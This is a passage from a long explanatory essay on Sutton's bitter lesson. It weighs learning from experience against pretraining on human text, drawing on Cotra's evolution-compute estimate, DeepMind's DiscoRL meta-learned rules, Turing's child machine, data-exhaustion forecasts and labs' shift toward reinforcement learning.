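Before any of these proofs appeared, Sutton expressed a reservation about mathematics. He told Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is "more like standard planning", whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". Planning means using known rules to work out what would follow from an action, as AlphaGo Zero's search did. Lean makes mathematics look a lot like Go, because the rules are complete and a program decides whether an attempt has succeeded, so a model can practise without learning anything about the world.

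OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern particle physics, illustrates the difference. In October the company said that its model had proved that the theory rests on sound mathematics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists check it. Many physicists don't much mind whether the proof holds, since the theory's predictions already match their measurements. A proof would show that the mathematics is consistent, but not whether nature follows it.

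Einstein could derive much of relativity at his desk, but he needed facts about light that other people had measured, and later measurements could have proved him wrong. A model trained on text from 1900 might manage the same derivation, since that text would include reports of the early experiments. Someone would still need to test its predictions, unless it could run experiments itself.

A dispute in biology is closer to what Sutton has in mind. In September 2026 Anthropic credited its model Claude with a discovery about an enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen says it was already working on that system. This dispute is harder to resolve than one about an open conjecture. A model can't copy a proof that doesn't exist yet, but a laboratory may know a good deal about an enzyme before it publishes anything, and a model can learn this from a draft or from the way a researcher words a question.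 To credit Claude with the idea, one would need to know what the Copenhagen group had found and how much of it had reached the model. Deciding whether Claude had learned how the enzymes behave, in Sutton's sense, would also require knowing whether it had predicted the outcome of an experiment and revised its view after seeing the result.

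## Searching for a learning algorithm instead of imitating people

If evolution mainly gave animals a way of learning, developers could search for it directly instead of training on human text. Alan Turing proposed a similar approach in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He guessed that a machine able to hold a convincing conversation would need a program of about 10⁹ binary digits. He wrote about 1,000 digits a day, so sixty people working at his pace would take fifty years to write it. He thought it would be quicker to build a machine with the mind of a child and then educate it.

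Turing hoped that this child machine could be simple, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He didn't expect anyone to get the design right the first time, so he suggested building one, teaching it, and trying another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to work faster than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation that would fix it.

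Turing proposed to do part of the teaching by reward and punishment, which is essentially reinforcement learning. A pupil taught only this way receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, as Turing saw and DeepSeek later found with R1-Zero's right-or-wrong rewards. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted the machine to understand instructions as well. He taught a few things to a child machine of his own, but did not consider the experiment a real success.

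### The cost of repeating evolution

Turing left the selecting to a person. A computer could do that too, by simulating evolution until it produced a good learner, but the amount of computation would be enormous. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had done. She assumed that tiny worm-like animals accounted for most of it, and the sum is roughly

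10²¹ animals alive at once × 10⁴ operations a second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

The figure of 10⁴ operations a second fits a worm like *C. elegans*, which has about 7,000 synapses that might each pass on about one signal a second. The 10¹⁶ seconds equal several hundred million years.

By September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If the computation in the largest runs grew fivefold every year, closing the gap would take

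log(2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ log 5 ≈ 20 years.

Newer models have probably used more, but a fivefold increase shortens the wait by only one year. Money is a bigger problem. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, it would improve about a thousandfold in that time, and spending would have to grow 200 billion-fold to cover the rest. Starting from a run that costs $100 million today, that means spending $2 × 10¹⁹, about 200,000 years of the world's present economic output.

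The estimate may still be too low, since it counts only the computation done by nerve cells. A developer would also have to simulate the environment in which the animals evolve, including its physics, weather and predators. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so its success on Earth does not show that the same amount of evolution would usually be enough.

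There are also good reasons to think the estimate is too high. Most of the operations in the sum took place in small animals that were not ancestors of people. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and because it acts only through survival and offspring, a whole life provides very little information about which genes were useful. By contrast, gradient descent computes a correction for every weight from each batch of examples. Cotra gave this estimate only a tenth of the weight in her forecast.

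Developers can also start from parts that already work. On his blog, geohot, the programmer George Hotz compares the choice to two ways of building a radio. One could recreate the conditions that produced its inventor, including the attic in Italy where he worked, or take a radio apart and copy the pieces. Hotz would copy the brain's main parts in software, using a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) as the neocortex.

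### How DiscoRL found a learning rule

A search takes far less computation if people fix most of the design and let a computer look for one part of it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tried this with the rule an agent uses to learn. The paper called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic human ideas such as the value function. Researchers at Google DeepMind later described a much larger search, DiscoRL, in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025).

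A reinforcement learning rule determines how experience changes an agent's weights, and people normally write it as an equation. In DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, the agent estimates the future reward from each action. The equation moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the agent's estimate of future reward from the next situation.

DiscoRL replaces the equation with a neural network called the meta-network. The meta-network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets, which the agent's own network is trained to match. Some of the agent's predictions have no meaning set in advance, so the search also determines what they predict.

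The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. The researchers run a large population of agents, each in its own game and all learning from the same meta-network. They then calculate the meta-gradient, which measures how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjust the meta-network in the direction that raises those rewards.

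For example, suppose an agent has a single weight, and the rule is to change it by η × s, where s is a signal from experience. In one update, s is 2, and the agent's reward rises by 3 for every unit increase in the weight. If η had been larger by 0.01, the weight would have ended up 0.02 higher and the reward 0.06 higher, so the search increases η. DiscoRL adjusts every weight in the meta-network this way, across several updates and many agents at once.

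The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. The second, Disco103, also learned from ProcGen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments. The researchers then froze each rule and used it to train new agents that started from random weights.

Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, which were not used in the search that produced it. They also tested both rules on Crafter (a simple survival game), NetHack (a long and difficult dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, even where the images and available actions were very different from those in the search. The rules improved as the researchers added games and experience. Some of the new predictions gave advance signs of large rewards and of how varied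 the agent's choices would soon be.

### How closely this resembles evolution

In a commentary that accompanied the paper, Lehman (2025) compared this kind of search to evolution, since a slow process designs a faster one. What the slow process passes on is quite different in the three cases:

| | Evolution | Pretraining | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the slow process changes | The genome | The weights of a network | The rule for changing a network's weights |
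| What it learns from | Survival and offspring | Text that people wrote | Rewards in up to 103 games |
| What a new learner starts with | A body and a partly prepared brain | All the weights | Random weights and the rule |

Patel described evolution as passing on a way of finding knowledge, which fits DiscoRL better than it fits evolution. A newborn zebra inherits the ability to run, but a new DiscoRL agent starts with only a learning rule and can't do anything until it has practised. That rule should help learners in general.

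The search also used far less computation than evolution. Finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). At the chips' top speed, that is at most about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ times fewer than Cotra's figure for evolution. So little computation was enough because people had supplied the games, the rewards, the agents' networks and the set of rules that the meta-network could express.

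Lehman considers that last choice the main conceptual advance, because the set was wide enough to contain new ideas and smooth enough to search. But he says the same choice effectively rules out a truly different conception of reinforcement learning, which would take new human insight. He also doubts that a single line of small improvements, each following the meta-gradient, will lead to endless invention, since evolution kept many different lineages going at once.

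### Independent tests of the rule

Two small studies, each by a single researcher, suggest that the discovered rule is good but not clearly better than older ones. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined Disco103 in simple games. The rule keeps a running memory of how an agent's learning has gone, which helps the agent adjust to the scale of rewards, although nobody programmed this ability. Agents playing a game called Catch coped with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times the usual size. When Luo wiped the memory after every update, they coped only with rewards of the usual size or larger.

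Luo also reversed the effect of the controls midway through training to see how quickly agents would recover. DQN did slightly better than Disco103 when both learned from stores of old experience of the same size. Disco103 had seemed to recover better when DQN was learning from a larger store, but the reversal had made that old experience misleading.

Another test, DeepSea, addresses the cold-start problem directly. An agent finds the only real reward by choosing correctly at every step, so at a depth of 12 a random player succeeds on average once in 2¹² = 4,096 games. Disco103 learned to solve this depth in 12 of 15 runs, and DQN and another standard method each did so in 11. At greater depths, none of them was reliable. In a separate test, each run lasted 12,000 games, in which a random player would expect about three successes. Disco103 found the reward at least once in 11 of 15 runs,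 and the standard method other than DQN found it in all 15. Although Disco103 came from a search for a better learning rule, it still depended on finding the first reward by chance.

Gaspard tested whether the games in the search have to come from people by replacing them with 16 worlds made by random neural networks. In each world, a network computed the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and the reward depended partly on whether the agent followed a fixed random strategy. He kept only worlds in which a version of DQN could beat simple repeated actions. After 224.8 million steps, the resulting learning rule trained agents better than the untrained meta-network did in all 26 games he tried, including six that people had designed.

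DQN beat Gaspard's rule on all six of those games and Disco103 on four. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, DQN averaged 188 points, Disco103 94 and Gaspard's rule 47. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Disco103, because Gaspard used small networks and short training, while DeepMind had developed it with large networks that learned from images. Gaspard also ran his search only once. Still, if random worlds can improve a learning rule at all, the experience for such a search need not run out the way human text might.

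### Whether people will write the algorithm by hand

Steven Byrnes, who credits imitation with most of what language models can do, argued in 2021 that people will design the learning algorithm for human-level AI, because people had designed every well-known learning algorithm. In his view, an outer-loop search is slow and yields few bits of information, so it is better for tuning a design than for inventing one. He also expected an algorithm hidden inside a network to run badly if the network was built for something else. For example, a network that had to invent tree search inside itself might need orders of magnitude more computation than a program people had written for the purpose.

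One reader replied that Byrnes was ignoring the bitter lesson and research on evolving learning algorithms. A search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's main inventions. Byrnes answered that those researchers had deliberately chosen a set of possible programs that included this algorithm. The search supplied one short formula, and people had written the code around it, probably thousands of lines.

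Other readers pointed out that nobody had programmed in-context learning into GPT-3, an early large language model. Byrnes thought that in-context learning could only combine what the model already knew, and that people cannot learn linear algebra without changing their synapses. One reader suggested that a model might learn such a subject by writing to an external memory, which is roughly what agents now do when they keep notes.

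DiscoRL weakens Byrnes's historical argument, because its learning rule is a neural network that nobody wrote and that Luo could understand only by experimenting on it. It fits Byrnes's other expectation quite well, since the search supplied one part of a system that people had designed.

By 2026, language models were also doing some of the design work. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite five parts of a working reinforcement learning program, first separately and then together. They tested each new version briefly and fully trained only the few that did best, which cut the computation for one search from an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours to 87. The resulting programs improved on the starting program in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm.

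How much they improved depended on the starting program. The median gain was 39.8 per cent over the team's own version of SAC, a standard method for controlling simulated robots, but 2.6 per cent over strong open-source versions. On four of the nine tasks where both were available, the unevolved open-source program beat the program evolved from the team's own version. Training is also very noisy. One evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on the same task in three runs that differed only in their random numbers.

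In 16 of 17 searches with SAC, the winning program used a loss that limits the influence of unusually large errors. DQN already has a loss of this kind, so the language model may have been reusing an idea from its training text. The model does the job of Turing's experimenter, who can think about why a design fails instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. But it can do this because it was pretrained on human writing, so this way of searching for a learning algorithm also starts from human text. Lehman wrote that the current consensus seemed to favour it over the alternatives.

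### Sutton's design for an agent

Sutton's own proposal also leaves the basic design to people. He wants them to build in a way of learning and let experience supply everything the agent knows. In the September 2025 interview, he told Patel that such an agent has four parts:

- A policy chooses what to do in the present situation.
- A value function estimates how well things are going.
- Perception builds the agent's sense of where it is now.
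- A transition model predicts what will happen if the agent does something.

In temporal-difference learning, the agent compares the value function's successive estimates by calculating

surprise = reward + γ × new estimate − old estimate,

where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts the future. Suppose a chess player's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when it takes a piece. There is no reward yet, so with γ at 1 the surprise is +0.2, and the agent immediately becomes likelier to make that move in such positions. Sutton thinks the same mechanism could guide someone through ten years of building a company, because each sign of progress raises the estimate.

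He expects most of the agent's knowledge to come from the transition model, which learns from everything the agent senses and not only from reward. The model covers physics and also larger matters, such as how to travel from California to Edmonton. He argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent all of this in advance, so it has to learn about its particular job and colleagues as it works. In his design, the agent stores this knowledge in its weights, whereas a language model would have to keep it in its context.

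Sutton's OaK architecture, short for Options and Knowledge, adds a way for the agent to form its own abstractions. An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until one reaches the station. The agent goes through five steps again and again:

1. It constructs a feature, meaning something it can detect in its situation.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
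3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. It plans with that model, so it can think in terms of whole journeys instead of single steps.

The agent uses the results of planning to judge which features were useful and which to replace. Each weight also has its own learning speed, which the agent adjusts from experience. This is a small search for a better way of learning, and it happens during the agent's life instead of before it.

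Sutton told Patel that nobody has good automatic methods for getting an agent to apply what it learns in one situation properly to others. When networks do generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. Training a network on something new also often damages what it learned before, which is a serious problem for an agent that never stops learning. OaK depends on solving these problems, so for now it is a research plan.

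Sutton accepts one kind of inheritance. He said that every child has to learn about the world again, but a digital agent could learn once and developers could then copy it as a starting point for others. He thinks this would matter much more than learning from people. The copies would start with a rich prior that was not limited by what a genome can hold. The first agent would still face the cold-start problem, because it would have to learn without that prior.

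### The alternative by late 2026

Silver and Sutton set out the wider programme in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. It predicted that AI would come to improve mainly through experience, which would far outgrow the supply of human data, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Agents would adapt over months or years, and their rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate for a health assistant, rather than from a person's opinion of their answers. Silver and Sutton argued that agents need to test ideas against the world, because an agent that had learned to imitate people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits.

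One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean. It began with about 100,000 proofs that people had written and then generated 100 million of its own. That thousand-to-one ratio supports their forecast about where most training data will come from. But because the system started with human examples, it illustrates what Patel and Karpathy recommend at least as well.

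Researchers have demonstrated learning without human examples mostly in games. AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi, DreamerV3 found diamonds in a simplified Minecraft, and DiscoRL produced a competitive learning rule. In each case, people chose the game and the reward. No published agent has yet learned to use language or do an office job from its own experience alone.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to go much further. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it confirmed six senior hires but declined to comment further, and it had not announced a working system.

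Junhyuk Oh, one of the six, will run reinforcement learning at the company. He is the first-listed author of the DiscoRL paper and previously led the reinforcement learning work on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that was far weaker when it learned without human games.

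## What the bitter lesson says about human text

Ineffable Intelligence plans to do without human examples, which is one way to apply the bitter lesson. But *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) does not mention large language models, and researchers have cited it both for and against training on internet text.

### Four fields where computation won

Sutton drew his lesson from four fields in which researchers had written their own understanding of a problem into their programs. In chess, most of them wanted programs that used the ideas of strong players. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching up to 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalls these researchers objecting that people do not play chess that way. The same thing happened in computer Go twenty years later, when search and self-play made earlier work on the game's special features irrelevant.

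In the 1970s DARPA, the American military research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the separate sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from data how likely each state is to produce a given sound and lead to the next. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades came to dominate computer work on language. Early vision researchers searched images for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches. Modern networks no longer use these and keep little more than convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image.

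Sutton sees the same pattern in all four fields. Researchers build in what they know, which helps at first and pleases them, but progress then levels off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. Breakthroughs come from scaling up search and learning instead. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. If computing power stayed fixed, adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program, but far more computation becomes available in slightly longer than a typical research project takes.

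The winning systems all still depended on human contributions. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about computing, points out that Deep Blue judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook about half the value it would get for being on an open file if the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen guesses, without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. Speech recognisers learned from recordings of people, and the vision networks Sutton had in mind learned largely from photographs that people had labelled. In each field, researchers came to rely more on search or training than they had before, and wrote less into the program themselves.

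### Whether text counts as built-in knowledge

Sutton closes by arguing that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or symmetry. They should build in only "meta-methods" that can find that complexity themselves. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

On a strict reading of the bitter lesson, human knowledge in any form is a handicap in the long run. A language model contains more of what people have discovered than any earlier program, so pretraining would repeat the old mistake of building in human knowledge, on a much larger scale.

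On a looser reading, the bitter lesson is an objection to methods that stop improving as computation grows. A program of hand-written rules gets better only when someone writes more rules. Developers of a language model instead train a general network to predict the next token, and the same procedure extracts regularities from Finnish, Python and recipes without anyone writing in grammar or chemistry. Pretraining then passes the test if more computation makes the model better, and for years it did. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord writes that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that much of its progress came from this.

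The speech example supports the looser reading. Sutton counts statistical methods that learned from human speech among the winners, and he credits deep learning's later success there partly to huge training sets. If the lesson were that human data is always a handicap, this example would contradict it. But a speech recogniser has to learn how people talk, so recordings of people are its ground truth in Sutton's own sense, whereas for a system meant to find a new drug, what people have written about drugs is only a guide to the truth. The speech example shows that learning from human data can scale, but not that it suits every task.

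In a remark included in Nielsen's notes, Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. In some physics problems, by contrast, ordinary deep learning is almost hopeless until researchers build in the known symmetries, which are among the things Sutton says not to build in. People speak their languages fluently but cannot write down all the rules they follow, so Rezende would expect learning to beat hand-written knowledge in language.

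Sutton's position lies between the two readings. He told Patel it was "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He said adding more human text improves them, "so it feels good". He had described the early stage of every failed approach the same way. But later in the interview he listed the success of language models, alongside AlphaGo, among the surprises of his career, and called it gratifying because simple general principles were winning.

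Sutton stated the test most clearly in the 2026 conversation with Sequoia. He said the aim was algorithms that scale with computation, and the investor Alfred Lin suggested "rather than scaling with data". Sutton changed this to "rather than scaling with human input". By that standard, text has the same weakness as hand-written rules, because people have to produce it. Text had the great advantage that people had already written an enormous amount of it for other reasons, so how serious the weakness is depends on how much text is left to train on.

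### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the supply, and revised their figures in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and counted four bytes to a token:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Their full model, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Adding text that search engines do not index brings the total to about 3,100 trillion.

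Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. On the other hand, a developer can train on the same text several times. Each pass teaches less than the one before, and they assume that repetition is worth at most five times as much text. After both adjustments, the effective supply is about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion when they wrote, and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would reach the limit in

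log(400 ÷ 10) ÷ log 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years,

or around 2028. The authors' range runs from 2026 to 2032.

One can also express the limit in computation. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens for every weight, and each token costs about six operations per weight. A developer with D tokens would then train a network of D ÷ 20 weights, using

6 × D × (D ÷ 20) = 0.3 × D² operations.

For 400 trillion tokens this comes to about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, matching the paper's figure. Computation grows with the square of the amount of text, so a developer with a hundred times more computation needs only ten times more text. The largest run with a published estimate in September 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the amount at which text would run out, even if all of it had been pretraining. In a forum comment under *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an outsider separately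 reaches a similar figure, estimating that computation could grow another 100 to 400 times beyond the best models in use before text runs out.

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the supply of human text has held up better than their forecast of demand, which assumed that training sets would keep growing at the same rate. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, but laboratories then turned much of their effort to reinforcement learning. If training sets have grown more slowly since, the supply will last beyond 2028. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web grows by at most 10 per cent a year, and their count of human text excludes the new pages that language models now write.

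They suggest that synthetic data, or computer-generated training examples, might help developers get past the limit. Sutton told Sequoia this was "a big mistake", because any program that generates data is a tiny world compared with the real one. For example, he said, no generator could tell him what his interviewers were thinking. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, added that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good, and asked who would make it if all the engineers at the large laboratories went on holiday.

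Sequoia's Sonya Huang objected that self-driving companies train largely in simulation and do well. Javed answered that engineers must have kept correcting those simulators whenever they failed to match the road, and he would like the agent to do that work. His reply is fair for driving but weaker for mathematics, where a proof checker can reject bad examples without an engineer. AlphaProof's 100 million generated proofs are synthetic data, but the rules of Lean cover everything the system needs to learn about.

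### Whether laboratories became locked in

Sutton doubts that laboratories can simply move to another method when human text runs out, which makes the finite supply more important. In the essay he wrote that building in human knowledge and relying on computation are compatible in principle but usually conflict in practice. Researchers have limited time to divide between the two, they become psychologically committed, and building in knowledge complicates a method so that it makes less use of computation. He told Patel that people get locked in and "get their lunch eaten" by scalable methods, but added that he was speculating about the cause. He told Sequoia more bluntly that people who loved existing knowledge had wanted to minimise or dismiss learning.

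Laboratories' spending since 2024 is a reasonable test of this. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to receive about 100 times more computation in pretraining than in all later training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, and these made later training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that the techniques let a laboratory reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match a model that had needed $200 million and $2 million.

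Laboratories then expanded the later stage, reinforcement learning, tenfold every four months, according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. At that pace, spending on it would rise from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, matching the cost of the original pretraining. Growth that fast cannot last much longer than a year, because reinforcement learning soon takes up so much of the budget that expanding it further means expanding the whole budget.

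OpenAI went furthest in this direction. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came entirely from training after pretraining. By February 2026, Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta, was working mostly on reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

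The current split of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning is much less certain. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that laboratories were using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but he was repeating what people said on Twitter. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the vendor Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor said the same of its model Composer 1.5. The article claims the whole industry has made the switch, but Cursor's disclosure covers only its own product. Epoch AI has cautioned that there is little data on the scaling of reinforcement learning.

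The answer also depends on whether one counts operations or money. Reinforcement learning uses processors less efficiently, because most of the time goes to generating attempts. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that processors reach 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning, so if both stages used the same number of operations, two-thirds of the money would go to reinforcement learning.

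Even with these uncertainties, the psychological version of the lock-in claim looks wrong for this case. The companies that had profited most from imitation adopted learning from reward within about a year of finding a version that worked, and they spent money on it, which researchers who wanted to dismiss learning would not have done. Their pretrained systems could also still make use of computation. Sutskever pointed out that reinforcement learning can use a great deal of it, since each long attempt yields little learning.

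Laboratories added reinforcement learning to pretraining rather than replacing it. People still write many of the reinforcement learning tasks, which are part of what companies like Scale AI sell. Sutskever also gave a commercial reason for the attachment to pretraining, which Sutton's essay leaves out. He said companies saw pretraining as a low-risk investment because more data and computation reliably produced a better model, while research might produce nothing. He thought the word "scaling" itself had shaped what people did from about 2020 to 2025.

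Javed told Sequoia that Oak Lab could not simply apply its continual learning methods to an existing language model, because the weights also have to learn how to learn. Someone would have to train a new foundation model with those methods from the start. This technical lock-in is an obstacle for laboratories with expensive models already in use, but it comes from how they trained the models, not from the text. The new model he described could still learn from human text, with a different algorithm.

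He also gave a counterexample to the complaint that language models never learn after release. Cursor updates the weights of Tab, its code-completion model, from its users' behaviour, and he believed it did the same with Composer. Javed considers this inefficient, because Cursor pools data from thousands of users before each update, so no user can teach their own copy anything. Cursor's updates still show that a model can start from human text and keep learning from experience.

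None of this shows that text is the better starting point. The AlphaGo team could test a program trained without human games against its predecessor. Language researchers have no system trained without text to compare with theirs, so we can't tell whether they favor text because they are attached to it or because it is sensible to use the only method available.

### Whether larger pretraining runs still paid off

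If the supply of text were already the main constraint, larger pretraining runs should have started to disappoint, and in early 2025 one seemed to. Ord notes that GPT-4.5 used about ten times more pretraining than GPT-4 and that OpenAI then quietly retired it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 then came out with less pretraining than GPT-4.5, and many people concluded that scaling had stopped working.

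OpenAI's choice has other explanations besides a shortage of text. Epoch AI attributes it mainly to the better return on later training. Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would also have taken time and experiments that OpenAI could not spare while competitors were gaining on it. SemiAnalysis describes "pretraining problems" at OpenAI, since fixed, which suggests that some of the difficulty was specific to the company.

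Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was evidence to the contrary. Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar work and became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, credited its large improvement over Gemini 2.5 to better pretraining and later training, and saw "no walls in sight", though he was describing his employer's product. The investor Tomasz Tunguz called Gemini 3 the strongest evidence in a year that scaling pretraining still works, but he also said the two models had the same number of weights, which would make it evidence for better pretraining rather than larger pretraining.

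In 2026 some outside commentators took Anthropic's Mythos models as evidence that a much larger pretraining run could still produce gains, but they inferred this from the models' capabilities. Sutskever told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. By the calculation above, the text would allow an increase of roughly that size.

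### Fossil fuel, and obeying the lesson "practically"

In a December 2024 talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Sutskever compared text to fossil fuel. He said that computation keeps growing but "we have but one internet", and that its data "was like created somehow and now we use it", according to a transcript on CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He concluded that pretraining in its current form would end. The Decoder noted that a file, unlike oil, can be copied, and suggested that the knowledge a model can extract from it runs out instead.

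Patel used the comparison between human text and a fuel that runs out to defend pretraining. He argued that such a fuel can still have been the only way to get from water wheels to solar panels. He compared Sutton's objection to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because people want to drink it cold.

Patel's comparison of human text to fossil fuels assumes what he needs to show, that there was no other route. It also supports Sutton's warning about lock-in. Countries that industrialised on coal and oil built engines, pipelines and whole cities around them, and have found these fuels hard to give up even when alternatives are available. Their dependence did not prevent the invention of solar panels, however.

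The difference The Decoder noticed helps Patel more than his own analogy does. Oil is gone once someone burns it, but a laboratory can pretrain every new model on the same text. The finite supply limits text as a source of continued improvement, but it matters much less if text only has to get a learner started, since that stage doesn't have to grow with computation. Sutton's argument from the limits of the internet is strong against anyone who expects pretraining alone to keep producing improvements. Patel and Karpathy want to pretrain first and then learn from reward, so to answer them Sutton needs the separate claim that starting from human text does lasting damage.

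Karpathy accepted more of Sutton's criticism. Researchers call a method "bitter lesson pilled" if it benefits from added computation for free. Karpathy wrote that language models do not meet this standard in the ideal sense. He also asked how to prevent a human bias, but offered no answer. Still, he thought the models were "perhaps 'practically'" bitter lesson pilled, at least compared with much of what came before. This looser standard fits the examples in Sutton's essay. Deep Blue had 8,000 features and vision networks had convolution, but Sutton counted both as victories because they relied on computation much more than their rivals did.

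Karpathy still had reservations about the present course. He thought the leading laboratories might be too busy exploiting one approach, and that there was a very good chance that more powerful ideas existed than endlessly building benchmarks and training for them.

Sutton has also limited his claim. Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems could do research, because the number of researchers would then grow with computation and hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile. The lesson rests on computation getting cheaper while human effort does not. Sutton replied that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", and that what held for seventy years need not hold for the next seventy. He did not say it had stopped holding, and he still expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models.

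Sutton gave Patel no date for this. Nielsen had already complained that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which is little help to someone choosing a method for the next decade. In chess, twenty years passed between Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov and AlphaZero, which learned the game from its rules.
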